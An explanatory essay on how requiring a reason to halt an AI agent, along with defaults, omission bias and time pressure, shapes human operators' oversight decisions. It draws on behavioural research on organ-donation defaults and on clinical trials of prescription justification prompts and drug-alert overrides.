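# How the burden of justifying a stop affects human oversight of AI systems

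## How a burden on stopping could change what an operator does

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in before it causes harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies rely on it when they deploy AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little instruction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. An operator may fail to notice a problem, or she may notice it and let it pass. She may let it pass because stopping a system often calls for an explanation, while leaving it alone often does not.

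Suppose an AI agent is cleaning up an insurance company's customer records, supervised by one member of the data team. Late on a Friday, the agent posts a notice that in two minutes it will delete 3,000 records it has classed as duplicates. The supervisor opens a few, and two appear to belong to different people with the same name, but she has no time to check the rest. The deletion will go ahead unless she presses the halt button. If she presses it, she has to type a reason, her manager receives a copy, and the rest of the agent's work waits until Monday.

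If the records belong to real customers and the insurance company's operator lets the deletion run, she has allowed a harmful action to continue, which is a missed stop. If the records are duplicates and she halts the agent, she has made a needless stop. Pressing the button is an intervention, meaning any act by which an operator stops, blocks, changes or reverses what a system is doing. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call her choice "control", because it happens in real time and can prevent the harm, and would keep "oversight" mostly for governance and review after the fact. Many people use "oversight" more loosely, and the label matters less here than the paper's warning that some systems include a person only to tick a box and were not built to respect that person's judgement. This operator can at least stop the agent.

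### Default, effort, reasons and blame

Several things in this scene push her towards letting the deletion run, and it is easy to lump them together.

One is the default, which is what happens if the operator does nothing. Here the default is deletion, so the agent works under management by exception, meaning it acts unless a human vetoes the action, usually within a set time. Under management by consent, a system acts only after a human approves. Both terms come from the study of cockpit automation. Around 1990, an airliner's flight computer could fly a whole programmed route unless the pilot changed something, which is management by exception. But the Airbus A320 would not begin its programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enabled it, which is management by consent. The default decides what happens whenever nobody is paying attention, and experiments have found that it also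 influences people who are.

Effort, the time and work that each choice takes, can push an operator away from the default. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes AI writing assistants that return a long list of revisions with a single option to apply them all. The text stays as it is until the writer responds, so the default is to reject the revisions. But accepting all of them takes one click, while accepting only the good ones requires judging and acting on each one.

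Meeting a duty to give a reason also takes effort, but the operator has to give that reason to someone. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians* uses a definition of accountability as a relationship in which a person has an obligation to justify his or her conduct to a "forum", here the manager who gets the copy. A halt button hidden behind five menus might take as long to reach as the form takes to fill in, but it would create no such obligation. The justification cost of a choice is the combined effort, delay and exposure to blame involved in giving a reason for it. A rule or interface creates an asymmetric burden when it gives one of two choices a higher justification cost than the other.

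Operators can also be blamed where there is no form to fill in. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that people at the front line may be blamed for outcomes they had no control over. How much they are blamed can depend on whether they followed the machine's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Where the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants gave the doctor who accepted it 5.77 out of 7 for reasonableness and the doctor who rejected it 3.87. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment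 in the United States and Germany. The American gap was smaller this time, at 5.45 against 4.74, and 248 German physicians showed a gap of similar size.

Part of that gap is unrelated to AI, because a doctor who rejects standard advice gives an unusual dose. When both doctors gave the unusual dose, Americans and German physicians judged the one who followed the AI's advice to be more reasonable than the one who went against it, while German laypeople saw no clear difference. So agreeing with the AI gave doctors some protection, a form of what researchers who study bail decisions call reputational cover. The patient was harmed in every version, and the versions did not differ in whether the doctor had to write down a reason.

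Fear of blame can also make people more likely to block something. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people how acceptable a drug was for the American market. Participants who felt accountable were especially unwilling to accept risk from a drug that was not yet on sale. When the risk was moderate or high, they were also prone to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. Fear of blame reinforced the status quo, which in this case meant keeping the drug off the market.

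A designer can therefore change one of these pressures and leave the others in place. If the insurance company moves its agent to management by consent, the deletion waits for approval and no longer goes ahead by default. But if "approve" is one click and "decline" opens the old form, the burden on stopping is the same as before.

### A threshold for stopping

A small model shows how such a burden could matter. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, H the loss if it is, and C the cost of a needless stop. Let Js be the cost of justifying a stop and Jc the cost of justifying a decision to continue. An operator who lets the action run faces an expected cost of pH + Jc. If she stops it she pays Js whatever happens, and she pays C as well if the action was harmless, so her expected cost is (1 − p)C + Js. Stopping is cheaper when

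pH + Jc > (1 − p)C + Js

and, rearranged, when

p > (C + Js − Jc) / (H + C).

The values below are illustrative; nobody has measured them. H is 100 and C is 5 when the operator feels the full consequences of her choice, and each is a tenth of that when she does not.

| Situation | H | C | Js | Jc | She stops when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons required | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.8% |
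| Reason for stopping only | 100 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 14.3% |
| Reason for either choice | 100 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 4.8% |
| She bears a tenth of H and C; short form for stopping | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 14.3% |
| She bears a tenth of H and C; long form for stopping | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The two burdens affect the threshold only through the difference between Js and Jc, so equal burdens cancel. They still add to the operator's work, however. An agent may take hundreds of harmless actions for each doubtful one, and filling in a form for every decision to continue would be a lot of work just to return the threshold to 4.8%. Reversing the burden does not help either. With a burden of 10 for continuing and none for stopping, the formula gives a negative threshold, and the operator would halt actions that she knew to be harmless.

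If the form in the second row of the table really costs 10 and yields nothing of value, the operator is right to count that cost and stop an action only when the chance of harm is above 14.3%. In that case, the form is what needs fixing. The row with the short form is more worrying. Take a hundred actions that each have a 10% chance of harm. Letting them all run leads to an expected loss of 1,000. Stopping them all leads to a loss of 550, made up of 450 from needless stops and 100 from forms, so stopping is better by 450. But the operator herself loses 100 if she lets them run and 145 if she stops them. Letting them run therefore saves her 45 and leaves everyone together 450 worse off. With the long form, she would gain nothing by stopping even an action that she was certain would do harm.

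Real operators are not that selfish, which is the obvious objection to the model. Most people would halt the deletion if they were sure, even if they had to fill in a form. The formula represents concern for others as a larger share of H and C, and this has a large effect. An operator who feels half of both as her own, and faces the short form, stops at 6.7%. In the model, the influence of a small personal cost depends on how much of the larger loss the operator feels, but this gives no reason to think that operators in general stop at 14.3% or at any other figure.

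The formula is related to one that doctors have used for decades to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives a version in which treatment is right when the probability of disease exceeds one divided by one plus the ratio of benefit to harm. A treatment that does nine times as much good as harm is therefore worth giving when the probability of disease is above 10%. For the insurance company's operator, the benefit is the avoided loss and the harm is the needless stop. The ratio is 20, so the threshold is again 4.8%. The researchers gave vignettes about lung clots and leukaemia to 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose. The first vignette for each disease had told them the threshold, so this is better evidence that doctors can follow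 such a rule than that they arrive at one unprompted. A model that added intuition and the regret they expected to feel, over failing to help or over treating needlessly, predicted their choices better than calculation alone.

Financial penalties also shift people's decisions in the predicted direction. Maqbool, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Security*, had students at an Indian engineering institute play attackers and defenders over 50 rounds, for a bonus of at most 11 US cents. When a false alarm and a missed attack each cost the defender 5 points, defenders acted in 46% of rounds. This fell to 31% when the fine for false alarms was raised to 50 points, and rose to 62% when the fine for misses was raised to 50 instead. The attackers adapted, which complicates the comparison, but defenders who faced the large fine for false alarms defended less than the baseline group even though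 they were attacked more often. The fines changed the penalty for each error, which corresponds to H and C. No defender had to explain a decision, so the effect of Js remains a prediction.

### When a higher threshold is the better one

An operator with a higher threshold for stopping misses more harmful actions but also halts fewer harmless ones. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, a study of which injured patients doctors transfer, describes this tradeoff using signal detection theory. Doctors see injuries on a scale from minor to severe and transfer patients above some point on it. If their ability to tell serious cases from minor ones stays the same, raising that point produces more misses and fewer false alarms. Similarly, if having to fill out a form deters an operator from stopping a hundred actions that each have a 10% chance of harm, about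 ten harmful actions go through along with about ninety harmless ones.

Whether that trade-off is bad depends on the stakes and on how accurately the operator judges danger. Without a form, an operator who believes every risk is three times as large as it is will stop actions whose true chance of harm is only 1.6%. With a form that adds a burden of 10, she stops at a true chance of 4.8%, the same point at which a well-informed operator without a form would stop. A burden on stopping can therefore correct for an operator's tendency to overestimate risk, though only bluntly.

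Needless stops can do more harm than delaying a single task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine agents' main attraction, which is that they work on their own. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that review gets worse when requests for approval come too often or leave too little time. An interface that interrupts the operator over every small doubt may therefore leave her less able to catch serious problems. These harms have to be weighed against H, which grows when nobody can undo the action, and some of what agents do may be impossible to roll back.

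*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies handle unlikely disasters, uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's principle that well-designed safety procedures take into account how serious the consequences of an error would be. Requiring the same form for every halt violates this principle, because in the model the form triples the threshold for stopping whether the agent is about to delete a draft or the whole customer database.

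So far p has been fixed, but in practice the burden may change it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions shape how an overseer interprets what she sees. If so, an operator who dreads filling in the form may come to see the two suspicious records as duplicates. This suggestion is part of a framework, not an experimental result. However, an experiment has tested the more hopeful possibility that writing a reason improves people's judgment.

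Tao and colleagues gave university students AI suggestions for revising a piece of their own writing, some sound and some deliberately flawed. About half of the 129 students in the main comparison had to write a reason each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to choose. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who didn't. They did not accept fewer of the sound suggestions (86% with reasons, 81% without), so they had become better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just pickier. However, many of the written reasons were superficial, and the stakes in revising an essay are much lower than when an AI system might delete a customer's record.

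The students had to justify both choices, so the experiment did not test a duty to justify only one. A form that appears only when the operator presses "halt" might also improve her judgement and help her avoid some needless stops. But it can prompt her to reconsider only the actions she was already about to stop, not the ones she lets run.

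## What experiments on defaults, inaction and time pressure found

Suppose the insurance company drops its form, so the operator can halt the agent with one click and no explanation, but the deletion still goes ahead if she does nothing. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades whether this kind of default changes what people choose, mostly by asking members of the public about organ donation, savings or shopping. Their experiments almost never require anyone to give a reason. This limits what we can learn from them about the burden of having to justify a choice, but it lets researchers measure the effect of a default without that burden.

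### Organ donors and a single click

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran the best-known of these experiments in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. One group read that residents were not donors unless they changed their status, another read that residents were donors unless they changed it, and a third had to choose without a default. In the first group 42% chose to donate, compared with 82% in the second and 79% in the third. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap. Compared with having no default, the donor default barely changed the share who chose to donate, while the non-donor default cut it by almost half.

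Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four countries where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% had agreed to donate, while in seven opt-out countries between 86% and nearly 100% counted as having agreed. But people in opt-out countries count as agreeing even if they have never thought about donation. Actual donations differed far less, at an estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate. Similarly, an oversight log showing that an operator let 99% of actions run doesn't show which actions she judged harmless and which she never looked at.

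Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment as part of a study of 1,920 Americans, *Defaults versus framing*, and found the same effect, but much smaller. When people had to opt in, 62.5% agreed to donate, compared with 73.5% when they had to opt out. That is a gap of 11 percentage points, down from 40 in the original. Among people given no default, 69.7% agreed, which was again closer to the opt-out group.

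The same team failed to replicate a related experiment, in which people who had filled in a health questionnaire decided whether to be notified about further surveys. The default made no difference (61.1% agreed under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out), but the wording did. When the option read "Notify me", 92% agreed, compared with 29% when it read "Do NOT notify me". A further version, about receiving information on organ donation, is harder to interpret. The default did seem to matter (50% against 37%), although the paper's abstract describes this version as a failure to find a default effect, and the effect of the wording ran in the opposite direction. Anyone redesigning a halt button should probably pay at least as much attention to how people read the label as to which option is preselected.

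### How large the effect is, and why it varies

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, more than half of them from a single study. On average, making an option the default moved the group's average choice towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). If the choice is how much to save, and the amounts follow a bell curve, the average person with saving as the default would save more than about 75% of the people who had to opt in. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points, so if 40 people in 100 choose something when they have to opt in, about 67 would keep it when they have to opt out.

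But few studies found an effect close to that average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed people moving away from the default. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

To explain the rest, Jachimowicz and colleagues used a theory in which defaults work through three channels. People may take the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. They may stay with it because switching takes effort. They may also feel that they already have the default option and dislike giving it up. Two trained raters scored how strongly each study was likely to trigger each channel. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested a recommendation or a sense of already having the option, though the second result weakened in one version of the analysis. Effort made no detectable difference.

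The researchers warn against treating this result as evidence against the idea that a tedious form discourages people from halting an agent, because the studies they collected hardly varied how difficult it was to switch. In real institutions, that difficulty varies a great deal. Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The insurance company's form is closer to the notarised statement, and the meta-analysis included almost no studies of requirements like that.

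The effect of defaults also varied with the subject of the choice, and was larger for purchases and smaller for environmental choices. The researchers suggest in *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* (Behavioral Scientist) that defaults have more influence over people who care less about the decision, but they did not measure how much people cared. A later meta-analysis, *The Nudging Effect of Default Options* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), also found larger effects for decisions about money than for those about health or the environment, and larger effects in Western cultures than in Eastern ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues could not explain most of the variation they found, even after accounting for the subject, the channels and several other features.

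Published averages may also be too high, because journals prefer striking results. This became a public dispute in 2022 over "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A large meta-analysis had put the average effect of 447 nudges at d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data and lowered the average to 0.04. Another team, led by Barnabas Szászi, arrived at −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The statistics blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions is meaningless even when corrected. Maier's group acknowledged in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation was an important issue, and PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022) quotes their view that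 some nudges might work even if the average one does not. The argument has since spread to research on climate-related behaviour, where Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

Defaults may be an exception to the general criticism of nudges. Laurens van Gestel argued that this criticism does not apply directly to defaults in his review of a planned replication, published in Chambers (2023), *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*. He noted that Szászi's team had named defaults as one of the few cases where they still expected large and consistent effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked the studies they collected for publication bias and estimated that, if anything, studies with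 large effects were missing, though they cautioned that such checks can mislead when studies differ this much. The organ-donation replication is harder to dismiss because the researchers registered their plan in advance and used a far larger sample than the original. They found an effect about a quarter of the original size. A designer who expects a new default to change 27 in every 100 decisions should be prepared for a much smaller number.

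### Keeping things as they are, or doing nothing

Staying with a default usually means both keeping things as they are and doing nothing. For an operator watching an AI agent, these can be different choices, so it matters which one people prefer.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave hypothetical decisions to 486 students, most of them in business school. In one problem the student had inherited money and had to choose an investment. Some students read that the inheritance was a sum of money, others that much of it was already in one of the investments on offer and that switching would cost almost nothing. An option usually attracted the most students when it was the status quo, fewer when nothing was, and fewest when some other option was. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the pattern in two equations:

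share choosing an option that is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share choosing an option that is not = 0.83 × neutral share

The neutral share is the proportion who choose the option when there is no status quo. Suppose 90% of operators would halt an action if neither choice were the status quo. If continuing became the status quo, the equations predict that about 75% would halt it, so the share letting it run would rise from 10% to about 25%. These figures are based on unpaid students and are not a forecast for operators, but the calculation shows that a modest bias can more than double missed stops when most people would otherwise have stopped.

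In another of their problems, students leased aircraft for a regional airline in two successive years, with a new economic forecast each year and no cost for changing the fleet. Of 23 students who began with a bad forecast, 43% leased the larger fleet. Of 28 who began with a good forecast and then received a bad one, 57% leased it for the bad year. The groups were small, but the situation resembles that of an operator who has approved an agent's early steps and then sees worse evidence.

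In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the 1988 problems with two samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found strong support for status quo bias in the problems about a budget, an investment and a college job, but not in the one about the colour of a car.

In most of these problems, keeping the status quo also meant doing nothing. *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated the two with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred inaction, even though it now brought change. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports two further results from that work. When both options required action, people showed no preference for the status quo, and when neither option preserved the status quo, they still preferred to do nothing. Much of what looked like attachment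 to the status quo was therefore omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by failing to act. Omission bias probably doesn't explain all of it, because Schweitzer found a preference for the status quo where inaction was not an option, and Baron and Ritov found a separate preference for the status quo in their own later experiments.

Regret may be part of the reason. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who had ended up with the same result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the other choice would have paid more, about two-thirds of the students thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel better. When the other choice would have paid less, slightly more than half thought the investor who had switched would feel better, a majority small enough to be due to chance. An operator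 who halts an agent unnecessarily is in the position of the investor who switched and would have done better by keeping his shares.

An earlier experiment by the same pair gives a rough idea of how strong the bias can be. Participants imagined a flu that would kill 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that could itself kill some. Most would vaccinate their own child only if the vaccine killed well under 9 in 10,000. The average limit in this group was about 5, so they weighed a death caused by the vaccine about twice as heavily as a death from the flu. If the insurance company's operator gave double weight to the harm of a needless stop, then in the earlier model, with H at 100 and C at 5, her threshold for halting would rise from 4.8% to 9.1% even without a form. Decisions about one's own child are unusually emotional, so the bias may be weaker at work.

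How an omission bias affects oversight depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. Under management by exception, the agent deletes the customer records unless she intervenes, so a reluctance to act favours the deletion. A wish to keep the records as they are favours halting it, so the two biases conflict unless she has come to see the running agent as the status quo. Under management by consent, the records stay in place unless she approves the deletion. Both biases then favour stopping, and the same operator who missed harmful deletions under management by exception will hold up harmless ones. Tetlock and Boettger's participants similarly hesitated to let a useful but risky drug onto the market. People who dislike acting don't necessarily dislike stopping things, and a designer can use that by making the pause automatic.

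### Two seconds to decide

A veto window adds a deadline to the default. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) tested the effect of a deadline in four experiments about giving a 10-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. The default was to donate for half the participants and to keep the money for the other half.

The first experiment, with 122 people, set no time limit and recorded how long each person took. Overall, the default made no difference. People who decided in less than 1.6 seconds donated more often when donating was the default, and people who took longer than 3.9 seconds donated less often when it was. Quick and slow deciders may differ in other ways, so in the remaining experiments the researchers gave some participants two seconds and the rest as long as they liked. The table gives the percentage who chose to donate.

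| Experiment | Two seconds, default to donate | Two seconds, default to keep | No limit, default to donate | No limit, default to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (119 people) | 73% | 31% | 50% | 57% |
| Third (222 people) | 86% | 32% | 74% | 57% |
| Fourth (637 people) | 86% | about 30% | 66% | 64% |
| Pooled, with pilot studies (2,359 people) | 78% | 33% | 61% | 51% |

In the pooled data, the default changed the donation rate by 45 percentage points when people had two seconds to decide and by 10 points when they had no time limit. Without a limit, the difference was not statistically significant in any individual experiment. White and colleagues describe the effect without a limit as small, which is fair compared with the effect under time pressure. It is almost the same size as the 11-point effect in the organ-donation replication, where people could also take their time.

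It is less clear what happened during the two seconds. In the third experiment, people with the limit took 2.0 seconds on average and varied very little, so many of them must have been at or near the cut-off. Some may have relied on the default because they were hurried. Others may have wanted to switch but run out of time, and so been given the default. In the fourth experiment, only some participants were told about the limit. The default changed donations by 65 points among those who did not know about the limit and by 46 points among those who did. White and colleagues think that people who knew about the limit corrected for the default's influence. A simpler possibility is that people who didn't know about the limit didn't hurry, so more of them ran out of time and got the default. However, they did not report feeling less able to respond, which counts against this explanation.

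The customer records disappear whether the operator was swayed or merely slow, but the remedy depends on which it was. A countdown clock could help an operator who does not realise how little time she has, though it won't help one who cannot finish checking in time.

Two seconds is also a very short time. White and colleagues found only two earlier studies that had looked directly at time and defaults, and neither found an effect. In one, about light bulbs, quick deciders took about 20 seconds and slow ones about a minute. In the other, about hotel amenities, the two groups took four and a half minutes and five minutes. White and colleagues argue that these times were too long, or too similar, to reveal an effect. None of these studies tested a two-minute limit on a task that needs an hour. The insurance company's operator would have to check 25 records a second to get through all 3,000 before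 the deletion, so she is more hurried, relative to her task, than the donors were. The time available probably matters mainly relative to the time the decision needs, but these experiments varied only the limit and kept the decision the same.

Ample time does not always remove the effect of a default either. White and colleagues class joining a company pension plan as a slow decision, yet 86% of new employees were in the plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with about 50% when they had to sign up. People with plenty of time can keep putting off a decision and so end up with the default.

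### From survey takers to trained operators

None of these participants was a professional supervising a machine. The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues gives little reason to think that operators are more careful about defaults because they act on behalf of other people. It recorded whether each choice mainly benefited the person making it or somebody else, whether it had a real financial consequence, and whether it took place in the field or the laboratory. None of these predicted the size of the default effect. However, "somebody else" often meant the recipient of a donation, and few participants could have done serious harm by leaving the default in place.

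Expertise should help more. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the bias was weaker when people had a stronger preference, and an operator who recognises a disastrous command has a very strong one. A default is more likely to affect her in the doubtful cases where a company most needs her judgement, such as that of the two customers with the same name, when she has a reason to worry but no firm view.

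An operator's job may also change what counts as inaction. In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov discuss evidence that people are sometimes biased towards action, and a suggestion that some apparent omission bias is really a preference for whatever is normal. Halting an agent is normal for an operator who intervenes every few minutes, but it is a departure from routine for one whose agent has run untouched for a month, so custom as well as the default favours leaving that agent running.

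A month of smooth running could strengthen the default through endorsement, meaning that people treat a default as a recommendation, because the operator has learned that the agent is usually right. A few bad errors could weaken it, because people are less likely to follow a default when they distrust whoever set it. The donors and students in these studies mostly chose once and never learned the outcome, so the studies can't show which effect is stronger after a thousand decisions, or how soon approval fatigue sets in.

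The largest gap in this evidence is that the choices had no correct answer. Whether to donate an organ is up to the donor, so a default that changes the choices of 11 people in 100 doesn't make those choices right or wrong. If a default changed 11 in 100 of an operator's decisions, it might cause 11 more harmful deletions or prevent 11 pointless interruptions. To find out which, researchers need tasks in which they know beforehand which of the machine's actions are mistakes.

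## Asking doctors for a written reason before they prescribe

A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold is almost always making a mistake, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses. Many doctors do it anyway, even though they know this. Unlike the studies of defaults, research on these prescriptions looks at trained people at work making a choice that has a right answer. Researchers have also tested whether doctors make the mistake less often when they have to write down a reason for the prescription.

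### A note in the patient's record

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports the main trial, which included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Every clinician received education about the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months.

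One intervention asked clinicians to justify ordering an antibiotic for a cold, acute bronchitis, flu or a similar infection. When they placed the order, an on-screen message warned that antibiotics were not usually appropriate and asked for a typed reason. The reason went into the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note", which colleagues could read. Clinicians who left the box empty could still prescribe, but the words "no justification given" would appear in the record instead. If they cancelled the order, they no longer had to give a reason.

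The second intervention also showed a message on the screen, but it only suggested other treatments and required no response. The third was a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the clinicians who had the lowest rates. The table gives the share of visits for these infections that ended in an antibiotic prescription.

| Intervention | Start | Month 18 | Fall | Fall beyond that of the controls |
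|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11 points | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16 points | 5.0 points |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18 points | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16 points | 5.2 points |

The control practices improved a great deal with only the education. They also knew they were in a study, and prescribing may have been falling anyway. Someone who looked only at the practices with the justification prompt would have credited the prompt with an 18-point drop. That drop was 7 points larger than the one in the control practices (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

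*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot trial of the same three interventions, shows how badly a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Prescribing for infections that do not call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year, a slightly larger drop than in the main trial's justification group, but the researchers found no significant link between the drop and any of the interventions. The pilot covered only about 3,100 visits in its intervention year, for respiratory infections of every kind, so it could easily have missed an effect of 7 percentage points. It neither supports nor contradicts the main trial.

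It is also unclear how much of the 7 points came from having to give a reason. The prompt interrupted clinicians, repeated the guideline and asked them to type an answer that others could see. The message suggesting alternatives also interrupted them but didn't ask for a reason. Practices that had it improved by 5 points more than the controls, though the difference was not statistically significant. The effects of the two messages differed by only about 2 points, and the trial was not precise enough to attribute that difference to the written reason.

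The results after the researchers ended the interventions are more informative. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report on the follow-up study, inappropriate prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next 12 months, while in the control group it kept falling, from 14.2% to 11.8%. (The follow-up used its own statistical model, and its figures for the end of the trial are about a percentage point higher than the original ones.) The gap between the groups shrank from 8 points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant. After 18 months of justifying antibiotics, clinicians had apparently not formed much of a habit of withholding them.

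The rate in the group that had received the emails rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, and that group still did significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly notice when a prompt disappears, or that the emails had made careful prescribing part of clinicians' self-image. This may overstate how well the effect of emails lasts. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices after a different programme of education and peer comparison. Clinicians there prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it, and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped.

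### When the software blocks the order

A hospital can also make the unwanted choice much harder. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial that they and their colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and first published in *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Many drug warnings concern remote risks, but Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter" in a statement from Penn Medicine, the university health system that runs the hospitals.

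The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to one of two procedures. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered the second drug for a patient already on the first, which was the hospitals' normal practice. In the other group, the software refused the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason only seven times.

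The researchers counted it as a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 blocked orders, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered the block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The ethics board supervising the trial ended it after about six months instead of the planned seven, because monthly checks had found four patients whose treatment was delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive measure. Two more went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. None of the four records showed an infection or a clot that the delay could have caused, but the board considered the lapses serious enough to stop the trial. The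 same board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the block would work that it did not want to deny it to the control group.

The four patients were among only 52 whose orders were blocked. The trial's measure of success could not have revealed the problem. If a clinician did not reorder a drug within ten minutes, the researchers recorded the desired response, whether the clinician had reconsidered or had given up on a drug that the patient urgently needed.

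Nobody knows whether the block did more harm than good overall. Strom and Schinnar point out that to find out, someone would have had to review the records of the patients who did receive both drugs and count the bleeds. The board had evidence of delays but no count of prevented injuries, which probably made stopping easier to defend than continuing, whatever the true balance was.

The trial is also weak evidence about the effect of having to give a reason. Clinicians had to explain themselves to the pharmacist, but the block also made the order fail by default unless they took a further step, and it required a phone call. But the trial does show that a burden heavy enough to change most decisions will also fall on the people who were right to go ahead. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes another case. This review of 69 studies found that almost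 all alerts improved prescribing. One exception was an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, after which surgical infections rose.

### Reasons picked from a list

Most drug warnings are far easier to get past. A window appears, the doctor dismisses it, and the software may prompt for a reason, usually from a menu. Dismissing the warning is an override because the doctor departs from the software's recommendation. This kind of override lets the prescription go ahead, whereas an operator who overrides an AI agent may be stopping the agent's action.

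Doctors override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The reviewers learned little from the most common reasons doctors gave for dismissing a warning, such as "Will monitor".

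Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding a drug warning does not appear to reduce overrides. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected data on 3.1 million warnings at ten American sites. Doctors overrode 93% and 90% of warnings at the two sites that always required a reason, and 90% overall at the eight where it was optional. The sites differed in their software and in which warnings they showed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of requiring a reason. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, compared published studies and also found that a compulsory reason did not appear to make doctors accept more warnings. The only change that seemed to help was sending some warnings to pharmacists, who could decide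 which to raise with the doctor.

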